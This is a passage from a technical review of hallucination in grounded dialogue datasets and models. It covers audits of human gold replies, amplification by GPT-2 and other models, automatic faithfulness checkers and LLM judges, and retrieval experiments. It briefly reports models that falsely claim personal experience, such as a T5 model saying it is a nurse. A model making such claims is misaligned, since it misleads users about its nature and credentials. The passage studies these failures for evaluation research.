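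The FaithDial workers answered almost the same opening question, and their figure is close to that of the audit's crowdworkers. However, the researchers kept only conversations that the apprentice had started, so the sample was not random. Rashkin and colleagues used only replies to turns containing a question mark, hoping to avoid small talk. But apprentices also ask wizards about themselves, and wizards can't answer those questions with a sentence from Wikipedia.

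### Opinions, anecdotes and added facts

Disclosure made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Edification was also common. These replies stated facts, true or false, that were not in the source text. In other hallucinated replies, the speaker acknowledged unsupported claims or asked irrelevant questions. By contrast, more than 70% of the replies labelled as entailment gave objective information.

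The instructions to the writers probably explain much of this. Wizards had to be engaging and avoid parroting their source sentence. Dinan and colleagues observed that the speakers exchanged "a mixture of facts and personal feelings", and did not present this as a fault. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also asked for engaging conversations in Topical-Chat. Workers rated each message from their partner on a scale from poor to excellent, and earned a bonus for exceptionally good conversations.

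CMU-DoG had a rule against outside knowledge and still has a rate of 66.5%, but Zhou and colleagues also asked workers for their opinion of the film. When only one worker had the document, that worker had to argue for or against watching the film. When both had it, Zhou and colleagues told them to imagine they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it. A film summary does not contain the worker's own opinion, so a worker who gave one as instructed would produce a hallucination under the audit's definition.

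The source text also did not always answer the question the wizard was asked. For FaithDial, a linguist read 400 wizard replies from 45 conversations and found questions like this in 48% of the conversations. Of the replies in which the wizard admitted not knowing, half followed factual questions, 30% followed personal questions and 20% followed requests for an opinion. The FaithDial wizards could say that they didn't know, but the original wizards were playing a knowledgeable partner, so they had a strong reason to answer from memory or make something up.

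The audit did not test whether the instructions caused the hallucinations, which would require giving two groups of writers the same texts but different instructions. FaithDial comes closest to such a test. Its workers were told to rewrite replies using only the source text, and 94.4% of the 500 rewrites checked were faithful. People can clearly do the task when asked, although these workers also had more training and were revising existing text.

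### Do models amplify hallucination?

The same two linguistics students then judged 200 replies from each trained model. GPT-2 is a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019. DoHA uses separate attention mechanisms for the source text and the dialogue history. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with control codes that steer it towards objective, supported statements.

| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia: all hallucination | Of which full | Uncooperative | Entailment | CMU-DoG: all hallucination | Topical-Chat: all hallucination |
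|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (gold replies) | 62.0% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 24.1% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 66.0% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 39.6% | 7.1% | 12.7% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 31.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues use "amplification" to mean that a model hallucinates more often than the people whose replies it learned from. They conclude that all the models do this, except CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. Their evidence is strong for GPT-2, which exceeds the human rate by 15 to 19 points on every dataset. For DoHA, the evidence is strong only on Topical-Chat, because its gaps of six or seven points on the other two datasets could easily arise by chance. CTRL's rates on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat are within two points of the human rates, so they are no evidence of amplification.

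GPT-2 also hallucinates differently from the people it learned from. When Wizards hallucinated, they usually added something of their own to a supported fact, whereas GPT-2 tended to ignore the source text entirely. GPT-2's rate of full hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia was more than three times the Wizards' rate. For example, when a speaker asked what it thought about cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject and had been doing photography for over 15 years.

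CTRL's reply to the same question was "You're right", followed by a nearly exact copy of its source sentence. The annotators labelled this as entailment. Most of the replies they labelled as uncooperative also copied large parts of the source. CTRL's low hallucination rate is therefore less impressive than it looks. Only 19.5% of its replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of human replies.

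Some model errors have no obvious counterpart in the human conversations. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* collected labels for 12,288 replies from four models, each trained on the same three datasets, and about 70% of the replies contained unsupported information. For example, DoHA generated a reply in which Pokémon appeared on television in 1952 and was created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin. The source text names both men as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*. A human writer might add a fact from memory but would be unlikely to mix up the source's facts like this.

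Other annotations suggest that models don't always hallucinate more than their training data. Rashkin and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, on Wizard of Wikipedia and found that the source supported 39.8% of its replies, compared with 15.6% of the gold replies. This comparison is fairer than the audit's because both sets of replies came from the test data. The audit compared different conversations, taking its gold replies from the training data and its model replies from the test data. In the FaithDial experiments, annotators found hallucination in 48.0% of T5's replies for Wizard of Wikipedia, well below every estimate for the people who wrote its training data.

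Amplification therefore depends on the model. One likely reason is that T5 stays closer to the source's wording than GPT-2 does. On the FaithDial test conversations, T5's word overlap with the source was 61.7 out of 100, compared with 47.7 for GPT-2.

Dziri and colleagues suggest four possible causes of amplification:

- During training, the model always continues a human's words, but when it writes a reply it continues its own, so one unsupported word can lead to more. Researchers call this exposure bias.
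- The training loss pushes the model to give a high probability to every gold reply, including the bad ones, which may make its behaviour unstable.
- The model may rank a faithful reply highest but miss it, because the software picks each word partly at random.
- The internet text that the model first learned from may have left it with biases that later training does not remove.

They tested none of these and left them to future work. They also infer from the rates that hallucination is easier to learn than faithfulness, but they did not measure how easily a model learns either. Identifying the cause of errors requires changing the training or the decoding and measuring the result, not just counting errors in finished replies.

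These models are also small and long superseded. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, and the rates here don't show how often a current assistant departs from a document. The rates for the gold replies still apply to anyone who trains or tests a model on the original datasets, because those replies haven't changed.

### Should an opinion count as a hallucination?

The main objection to the audit is that it judges friendly conversation by a rule meant for reference works. It counts "I love that film" as a hallucination, which makes the datasets look much worse than they would if the term covered only invented facts.

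If every hallucination labelled as disclosure were acceptable, the hallucination rate would fall from 62.0% to about 30% in Wizard of Wikipedia, from 66.5% to about 29% in CMU-DoG, and from 63.9% to about 25% in Topical-Chat. The lower figures are probably underestimates, because a reply that discloses an opinion can also contain an invented fact. The objection therefore applies to about half of the reported hallucinations. The rest would still be a serious fault in data for teaching a system to keep to its source.

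Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, used a rule that comes closer to meeting the objection. They trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on Wizard of Wikipedia and collected 3,600 replies, varying the decoding method and the way each model got its source sentence. Crowdworkers first rated how appropriate each reply was and how much it needed verification, without seeing the source. Of the 2,781 appropriate replies, 33% did not need verifying. The researchers put these in a separate class, which included opinions, suggestions, yes-or-no questions and personal information, such as a claim to live in the Arctic.

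Crowdworkers then compared the remaining 1,869 replies with their source sentences. When the source was the sentence the wizard had chosen, the smallest model hallucinated in 17% to 22% of these replies and the largest in 3% to 8%, depending on the decoding method. When the search system DPR supplied the source, the rates for all four models ranged from 18% to 43%. No decoding method was consistently better, so the results don't support the idea that random word choice drives hallucination. However, agreement between the crowdworkers was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for hallucination, where 0 is chance), and each combination of settings had only about 52 replies.

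A second round of annotation is more reliable, because its three internal annotators reached an alpha of 0.80 for consistency with the source. They judged 1,000 replies that the smallest model wrote when given the sentence the wizard had chosen. The first stage removed 416 replies, presumably almost all chit-chat, and the annotators judged 82 of the remaining 584 inconsistent with the source.

That is far below the 81.2% that the audit reports for GPT-2 on the same dataset. Excluding chit-chat explains much of the gap but not all of it, because even if all 416 removed replies counted as hallucinations, the total would be only about 50%. The two studies also treat mixed replies differently. One reply in the Santhanam study says the speaker loves pecan pie, then correctly repeats what the source says people serve with it. Santhanam and colleagues count this reply, and partly correct ones, as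 consistent, while the audit's rules would make the pecan pie reply a partial hallucination. But most of GPT-2's hallucinations in the audit were full ones, so this difference leaves some of the gap unexplained.

Santhanam and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the wizards' gold replies were consistent with their sources, and used 68,957 of them as examples of consistency to train an automatic detector. By the audit's count, most of those examples contain something the source doesn't support.

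The best answer to the objection is that models trained on anecdotes produce them too, and statements that were true of the crowdworker, such as "I love to surf", are false when a model makes them. In the audit, GPT-2 and DoHA both produced even more disclosure than the human writers. In a FaithDial example, a speaker asks whether the system has considered becoming a paramedic, and a version of T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia replies that it is a nurse and finds the hospital tiring. Someone who wanted medical information could believe that the system has medical credentials.

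Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, showed crowdworkers short exchanges from nine sources and asked whether a machine could truthfully have given the reply. The crowdworkers rated about 14% of the wizard turns from Wizard of Wikipedia as impossible for a machine. The audit found disclosure hallucinations in nearly a third of gold replies, so raters seem willing to accept many opinions from a machine. Their standard was generous because some of them had to imagine a futuristic humanoid robot. With about 100 turns per source, the 14% has a margin of error of about seven points.

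Raters judged about a third of the output from Blender, a chat model trained on a mixture of datasets that included Wizard of Wikipedia, to be impossible for a machine. This can't all be attributed to Wizard of Wikipedia, because the mixture also contained conversations in which workers played invented characters, and the raters judged about half of the sentences describing those characters to be impossible for a machine. Gros and colleagues concluded that developers who want to prevent such claims need more than raw model output and the existing safety filters.

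## How well automatic checkers agree with people

Annotators can read a few hundred replies per model, but researchers often want to score thousands, so most published hallucination rates come from automatic checkers. A checker is a program that compares each reply with its source text and returns a label or a score. It sometimes passes an unfaithful reply (a miss) or flags a faithful one (a false alarm), and both errors distort the measured rate.

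*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation. Let θ be the true share of replies that contain hallucination, *q*₁ the share of those replies that the checker flags, and *q*₀ the share of faithful replies that it passes. The measured rate is then

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested a checker called FaithJudge on summaries that people had already labelled. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained a clear hallucination (81.3%) and 27 of the 203 that contained none (13.3%). The table applies those two percentages to 1,000 replies from hypothetical models.

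| Replies with hallucination | Caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 41 | 126 | 16.7% |
| 100 (10%) | 81 | 120 | 20.1% |
| 400 (40%) | 325 | 80 | 40.5% |
| 700 (70%) | 569 | 40 | 60.9% |

For the model with a true hallucination rate of 5%, three in four flags are false alarms. The model in the second row hallucinates twice as often, but its measured rate is only a fifth higher. At a true rate of 40%, false alarms and missed hallucinations nearly cancel out, so the measured rate is almost right even though the checker got 155 replies wrong. FaithJudge's test summaries were unusually difficult, and the checker would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary replies, but any imperfect checker makes the differences between models look smaller in this way.

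*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ from it, and solving the equation for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p-(1-q_0)}{q_1-(1-q_0)}$$

This correction turns the 16.7% in the first row back into 5%. It fails when the checker is weak, because the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It also fails when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) counts invented titles in AI recommendations. One of its error rates for a film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

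### Word overlap and entailment classifiers

The simplest checkers count the words that a reply shares with its source text. The usual score, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Q²* in which the source describes coffee as slightly acidic and a model writes "coffee is very acidic". Three of the reply's four words are in the 16-word source, so it scores 0.3. A correct reply, "coffee is slightly acidic", would score only 0.4, and a correct paraphrase, "the drink contains some acid", would score zero. Later metrics such as BERTScore give paraphrases more credit by comparing numerical representations of the words, but they still measure resemblance, and a reply can closely resemble its source while contradicting it.

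Entailment classifiers match the definition of faithfulness more closely. Researchers train them on sentence pairs, such as those in the widely used MNLI collection, that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Neutral means the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second. To check a reply, the classifier takes the source text as the first sentence and the reply as the second.

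Unlike the sentences an entailment classifier is trained on, a reply in conversation may combine a greeting, an opinion and a fact, and the classifier returns one label for all of it. The neutral label covers both an invented fact and a harmless "that's nice". When Honovich and colleagues ran an entailment classifier on whole replies, it was right 65.3% of the time on a set where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

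### Checking by question and answer

Q², the checker that Honovich and colleagues proposed instead, breaks the reply into pieces and asks about each one:

1. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "coffee" in "coffee is very acidic".
2. A language model writes questions that have the marked phrase as their answer, such as "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model answers each question from the reply itself. If it doesn't return the marked phrase, the program drops the question. It also drops questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your", which usually concern opinions.
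4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source text, or reports that the text contains no answer.
5. An entailment classifier compares the two answers.

With *a*ʳ for the answer from the reply and *a*ᵏ for the answer from the source text, the score for one question is

$$s = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a^k \text{ matches or entails } a^r\\ 0 & \text{if they conflict, or the source text has no answer}\\ \text{word overlap} & \text{if the classifier says neutral}\end{cases}$$

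and the reply's score is the average over its questions. The classifier sees the question alongside each answer, which helps it recognise that "LA" and "Los Angeles" are the same place.

In the coffee example, the source text has no answer to "What is very acidic?", so the score is zero. Q² also caught a reply that rearranged its source's words. In the source, the giant panda is "a conservation reliant vulnerable species", but the dialogue model wrote that pandas are reliant on vulnerable species. When the second model was asked what pandas are reliant on, it found "conservation" in the source.

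Small talk can still cause errors. One reply correctly placed purple between red and blue but began by calling it "my favorite color". Q² generated the question "What is purple?", extracted "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, and marked it wrong. The filter missed this because "my" appeared only in the answer, not in the question. In a random sample, about 20% of replies yielded no usable question, so Q² used the entailment classifier instead.

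Three of the researchers labelled replies from two models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.85). Q², an automatic checker, correctly classified 77.3% of a set of 300 faithful and 300 unfaithful replies, using an untuned cut-off of 0.5. It caught 86.7% of the unfaithful replies but also flagged 32.1% of the faithful ones. The researchers left out faithful replies that were pure small talk and favoured unfaithful ones that read well, so the figures may differ on ordinary output.

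The paper also reports a correlation of 0.98 with human judgement at the level of whole systems. To get this figure, the researchers built imaginary systems in which 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the replies were unfaithful, and tested whether average Q² scores put them in the right order. Averaging over 350 replies smooths out individual mistakes, so a mediocre checker can rank systems well. With the error rates above, Q² would flag about 35% of the replies from the best system and 46% from the worst, which is the right order but far above the true rates of 5% and 25%.

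### BEGIN: a test for the checkers

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* introduced BEGIN, a benchmark for testing checkers on grounded dialogue. It contains the 12,288 model replies mentioned earlier. Three annotators judged each reply, and the majority decided its class. Their agreement was fairly good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7).

| Class | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | 23.5% | The source text supports all the information in the reply |
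| Not attributable | 70.1% | The source text cannot verify at least some of the information |
| Generic | 6.4% | The reply is too vague to convey new information, such as "I don't know about that" |

The generic class exists because a checker shouldn't treat an admission of ignorance like an invented fact. None of the scores tested, including word overlap, BERTScore and Q², could separate generic replies from unfaithful ones. Most gave generic replies the lower median score, so training a model to raise one of those scores would teach it to make something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

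The researchers measured copying by the average length of the passages that each reply took word for word from its source. Replies that copy are called extractive, and replies that restate the content in new words are called abstractive. Unfaithful extractive replies did better on average than faithful abstractive ones on every metric. Only Q² clearly separated faithful abstractive replies from unfaithful ones. When models are compared, one that copies more will therefore appear to hallucinate less, even if it changes a crucial detail in the copied sentence.

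Scores were also less useful with longer source texts. In CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, whose sources are much longer than those in Wizard of Wikipedia, faithful replies received nearly the same scores as unfaithful ones. Length is a plausible cause, since a faithful reply may draw on only a small part of a long text and so share few words with the whole. However, the comparison uses only three datasets, and they also differ in subject and style.

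In the benchmark's other test, entailment classifiers sorted replies into the three classes. None scored above 46 out of 100 on macro F1. For a single class, F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of that class it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. Classifiers trained on MNLI scored about 35. Their low scores are partly due to the test's design, which matched MNLI's "neutral" with the benchmark's "generic". In MNLI, an invented fact that doesn't contradict the source is neutral, so a classifier that applied this label as trained would be marked wrong. The best classifier was instead trained on about 8,000 examples made for the task. Many were made by swapping names or verbs in a source sentence and having GPT-2 write a reply to the altered version.

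### FaithCritic

A trained critic is a classifier that learns from labelled replies from the task itself. Dziri and colleagues built one from FaithDial. Their training set, FaithCritic, has about 14,000 wizard replies labelled as hallucination and 20,000 faithful ones, most of which are crowdworkers' rewrites. They trained the language model RoBERTa separately on this set and on three existing ones, then tested each version on BEGIN without further training.

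| Training data | Accuracy on BEGIN | Accuracy on FaithCritic's test set |
|---|---|---|
| FaithCritic | 71.6% | 86.5% |
| MNLI (general entailment) | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| DNLI (consistency in dialogue) | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| DECODE (contradiction in dialogue) | 58.8% | 38.5% |

FaithCritic beats general entailment data by more than ten points, so labels from the task itself evidently help. Its absolute score is less impressive, because about 70% of BEGIN's replies are not attributable and a program that rejected every reply would reach roughly 70% accuracy. This baseline may not apply, since the paper's abstract gives the 12.8-point gain over DECODE in F1, while the results table lists the same figures as accuracy.

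The critic may also have learned to recognise a style from its training set. Nearly all the hallucinated examples were written by the original wizards, and most of the faithful ones by people following FaithDial's instructions, who often had the wizard say it was a bot. A critic that took this second style as a sign of faithfulness would flag too few replies from models trained on FaithDial. Consistent with this, the critic flagged only 4.3% of the replies from one such model, while human annotators found hallucination in 23.2%.

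### Hallucinations written to order

Collecting spontaneous hallucinations takes a lot of work because someone has to find them. It is easier to have a person or a model write unfaithful replies deliberately, because the label is then known in advance. A checker that does well on these replies may do worse on spontaneous hallucinations.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, collected both spontaneous and induced hallucinations for the same conversations, taken from FaithDial. For the spontaneous part, five language models wrote 91,785 replies from the source texts, and GPT-4 labelled 23.6% of them as hallucinated. For the induced part, GPT-4 wrote 18,357 replies that contradicted the source and 18,357 that added something unverifiable. FaithDial's own replies served as the faithful examples, bringing the total to 146,856. The researchers trained a checker called HalluJudge on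 60% of the data and tested it on the rest.

The table includes balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated replies caught and the share of clean replies passed. Guessing scores 50% regardless of what proportion of the replies are hallucinated.

| Checker | Spontaneous: accuracy | Spontaneous: balanced | Induced: accuracy | Induced: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 79.4% | 58.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
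| GPT-4 (0125 version) | 82.4% | 69.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 68.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Always answering "no hallucination" | about 76% | 50% | about 33% | 50% |

HalluJudge is almost perfect on hallucinations produced on request, but on spontaneous ones it is barely better than always answering "no hallucination". Its accuracy and balanced accuracy imply that it detected only about 18% of the spontaneous hallucinations. Luo and colleagues nevertheless used it to measure hallucination in various models and concluded that most had low rates. For the five models that had produced the spontaneous replies, the rates measured with HalluJudge averaged 6.0%, a quarter of the rate measured with GPT-4 for the same models on the same kind of conversation.

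The contrast probably exaggerates how different the two kinds of hallucination are. In the induced part, GPT-4 wrote the hallucinated replies and people wrote the faithful ones, so HalluJudge could score well by distinguishing GPT-4's writing from human writing. In the spontaneous part, GPT-4 assigned the labels, so some of the checker's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. The three reviewers, one of which was GPT-4o, examined explanations only for replies that a checker had flagged, so they could find false alarms but not misses. Still, balanced accuracy on spontaneous replies also fell by 13 or 14 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were not trained on the dataset.

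CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, compared the two kinds with a different sort of checker. As a language model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that reads these instead of the text. The simplest one takes the hidden state **h** at a given word and estimates the probability that the word belongs to a hallucination:

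$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A stronger version pools the states across the whole reply and combines probes from every layer of the model.

For dialogue, the team had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write 924 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Annotators found hallucination in 70% of the replies. To create hallucinations deliberately, the team kept human-written replies and changed the source sentences. For example, one reply called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, so the team changed its source to call him one of the least well-known.

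| Probe trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.94 |
| Made to order | Spontaneous | 0.83 |
| Spontaneous | Made to order | 0.90 |
| Made to order | Made to order | 0.95 |

On the spontaneous replies, random guessing with a tuned frequency scored 0.79, so the probe trained on made-to-order examples had learned little that carried over. The probe trained on spontaneous replies beat an expert annotator, who scored 0.89. It was trained on hundreds of labels from the same annotators whose labels were the standard for scoring, which probably helped it match their habits. Only about 185 of the 924 replies were available for testing.

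As with HalluDial, the two types of hallucination also have different writers, since people wrote the made-to-order replies and Llama 2 wrote the spontaneous ones. The set's supposedly faithful examples are also gold replies, and the audit of Wizard of Wikipedia suggests that many of those contain something unsupported. But the pattern recurs in the study's other two tasks. Probes trained on made-to-order examples scored 0.66 on news summaries and 0.71 on restaurant descriptions, compared with 0.75 and 0.90 for probes trained on spontaneous ones. A checker's score on made-to-order hallucinations is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

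Probes take little compute and can flag a word as soon as the model writes it. But they need access to the hidden states, which companies rarely give for their commercial models, and CH-Wang and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task did poorly on the others. It's also unclear what the probes detect. They worked about as well on the hidden states of a smaller or larger Llama model that was only reading the reply, so the signal may not come from what happened inside the original model when it made the error.

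### LLM judges and contested cases

Recent work has largely replaced the older checkers with LLM judges, because the judges need no training on the task. The prompt contains the source text, the reply and a definition of hallucination, and the judge returns a verdict on the whole reply. In a common variant called RAGAS, a model first splits the reply into claims, and the score is the share of claims the judge finds supported by the source text.

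Judges do worst on cases that divide people as well. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, built a benchmark from such cases, using news and encyclopedia summaries rather than dialogue. They took passages that ten language models had summarised and kept those on which five popular checkers disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful parts of each summary with one of three labels:

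- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- Benign: it is clearly not in the passage, but common knowledge or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it.
- Unwanted: it contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither supported nor true.

The definition of hallucination used for dialogue includes benign additions. The annotators agreed well on which summaries were clean and which had unwanted content (an alpha of 0.75), but less well when the questionable label was included (0.58). Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

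The checkers' balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, with GPT-4o at 56%. Bao and colleagues chose the summaries because checkers, including GPT-4o, disagreed on them. This selection lowered GPT-4o's score, so the near-chance result doesn't mean that it guesses on ordinary text. On summaries from two other collections, Tamber and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy as between 76% and 85%, depending on the prompt and on whether it judged whole summaries or single claims.

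FaithJudge is a method meant to judge the hard cases more accurately. It gives the judge model other models' summaries of the same passage, with the hallucinations that annotators marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and nine such examples, balanced accuracy on FaithBench reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best prompt without examples. Both figures exclude the questionable and benign summaries. With both kinds counted as hallucinated, FaithJudge scored 77.6%. A strict definition would count the benign summaries as hallucinated, but FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84.

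The method needs human labels for every source text. That is practical for a benchmark that gives each new model the same documents, but not for an assistant that searches new web pages, because there are no labelled examples of those pages for the judge to use.

### Tests of judges in 2026

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters in scoring a university policy assistant's replies from 0 to 2 for groundedness, meaning support in the passages the assistant had received. GPT-5.4's average score was 1.67 and the human average was 1.63, but the kappa for agreement on individual replies was only 0.40. If most replies deserve full marks, two raters can have nearly the same average while disagreeing about which replies fail.

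High scores can also make people appear to disagree more than they do. For *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated 100 replies from a RAG system in commercial use, and their average for faithfulness was 4.78 out of 5. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.01 because almost every reply got nearly the same score. The automatic judge, Qwen3-32B, had a moderate correlation of 0.59 with their averaged ratings, but a sample with so few bad replies is weak evidence of whether the judge would catch one.

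Agreement was higher on single questions with supplied passages. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with scores from a RAGAS judge running on GPT-5.1. The judge was slightly more lenient than either expert. *ragR* (2026) reports that its RAGAS judge agreed with annotators on 90% to 93% of faithfulness verdicts, slightly less often than the annotators agreed with each other.

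There is less evidence for multi-turn conversation. In MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the judge from the earlier benchmark with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked that its scores still correlated with human judgements. A new judge for vague questions was right on 96.2% of 80 replies, but it assessed how each reply handled the vagueness, not whether the documents supported it.

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* describes a system that generates seven candidate replies and sends the one that GPT-4o-mini rates most faithful. Those ratings correlated at 0.89 with the organisers' scores, but those scores also came from LLM judges, and the two could agree because they fail to detect the same faults. Picking the highest-rated of seven replies makes this problem worse, because it favours replies with faults that GPT-4o-mini fails to detect.

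### What to ask of a reported rate

The definition of hallucination has to be settled first because it can change both a model's hallucination rate and its ranking. On FaithBench's difficult summaries, GPT-4o's rate is 39% if only unwanted content counts, 52% if questionable content also counts, and 66% if benign content is included too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models on the narrowest definition and joint seventh on the widest, because it often added true background information. Valjakka and colleagues found a similar effect in their labelling study when they changed only the judge's instructions.

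The error rate also depends on whether the checker scores claims, replies or conversations. If one of a reply's four claims is unsupported, the reply has a 25% error rate when claims are scored but counts as a complete failure when replies are scored. In *HalluDial*, HalluJudge flagged 2.8% of GPT-4o's replies but 11.7% of its conversations, because one bad reply was enough to fail a conversation.

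The choice of judge matters even when the definition and the unit are the same. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 tasks with the FaithJudge method, and the material included each model's own output.

| Model evaluated | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 (10.2%) | 31 (6.1%) | 71 (13.9%) |
| o3-mini | 64 (12.5%) | 29 (5.7%) | 94 (18.4%) |
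| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 (20.5%) | 72 (14.1%) | 110 (21.5%) |

The judges rank the models in nearly the same order, and none clearly favours its own output, but the strictest judge gives o3-mini a hallucination rate three times as high as the most lenient judge does. Rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a gap of a few points between two papers may not reflect any difference between the models.

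Finally, it helps to know how well the judge agrees with people on replies like those it scored. Separate rates for misses and false alarms are the most useful, because a reader can put them into the equation at the start of this section. Knowing only that the judge's average score matches the human average is the least useful. The human labels should also be independent of the judge. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people revised benchmark labels after seeing the verdicts and reasons of two language models, and the labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict. A fluent explanation can help a person notice a real error, but it also pulls their label towards the judge's answer, which inflates the measured agreement.

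## Training and decoding experiments

Researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by changing what a model reads before it replies, which conversations it trains on, how training scores its replies, and how it picks each word. The main experiments on dialogue date from 2021 and 2022 and use outdated models. Their comparisons are still informative because they test the same model with and without a change, but their hallucination rates don't apply to current assistants. The 2026 methods below come from question answering and summarisation, and nobody has yet established how well they work in conversation.

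### Adding retrieval

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested whether a chat model makes fewer mistakes when software searches Wikipedia before each reply. They fine-tuned BART-Large, a language model with 400 million parameters, on Wizard of Wikipedia. One version received only the dialogue history, while the others also received passages found by searching all of Wikipedia.

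The retrieval versions differ in how they combine several passages. Write *x* for the dialogue history, *z* for a passage, *y* for the reply and *p*(*z*|*x*) for the weight that the search gives to a passage. RAG-Sequence scores the whole reply against one passage at a time and then takes a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

RAG-Token takes the average afresh at every word:

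$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i}\sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

RAG-Token can combine a name from one passage with a date from another in the same sentence. A third version, FiD-RAG, processes each passage separately, then passes them all together to the component that writes the reply.

Researchers from the same lab judged 100 replies per model, on topics that did not occur in the training data.

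| Model | Passages | Contains an error | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Shuster and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination if part of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas. They did not check whether a source text supported it. For example, when asked for a favourite Elvis Presley song, the model without retrieval answered "Love Me Do" and dated it to 1999. FiD-RAG replied that it really liked "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly dated it to 1956. The second reply passes this test, although no passage could support the claim to like the song. The 7.9% is therefore not comparable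 with the rates in the audit of gold replies.

The drop from 68.2% is far too large to be due to chance. The drop in engagingness is less certain, because with 100 replies per model, only RAG-Sequence's 14-point fall clearly exceeds sampling error. The team attributes the lower engagingness to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text. One variant, which searched separately for each turn of the conversation, was about as engaging as the original model (85.0%) and made errors in 21.0% of its replies.

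Increasing the number of passages from five to 25 more than doubled FiD-RAG's error rate. RAG-Token's error rate rose less, and that rise could be due to chance. But its scores on the usual automatic measures improved with 25 passages, so a developer who relied on those measures would have chosen the version with more errors.

A model can also receive the right text and barely use it. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the word overlap between BART-Large's replies and the source sentence the human wizard chose was 17.7 out of 100 with no text, 26.0 with retrieval and 61.2 when the model received that sentence. On CMU-DoG, a dataset of conversations about films, the corresponding scores were 6.6, 8.2 and 8.6. Long texts keep this score low, since even a 20-word reply taken entirely from a 215-word section would score only about 17. However, the human replies in CMU-DoG scored just 5.2, lower than the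 model with no text. Models are trained to predict the human's next reply, so if the human rarely drew on the text, a model gains little by learning to use it.

### Control codes

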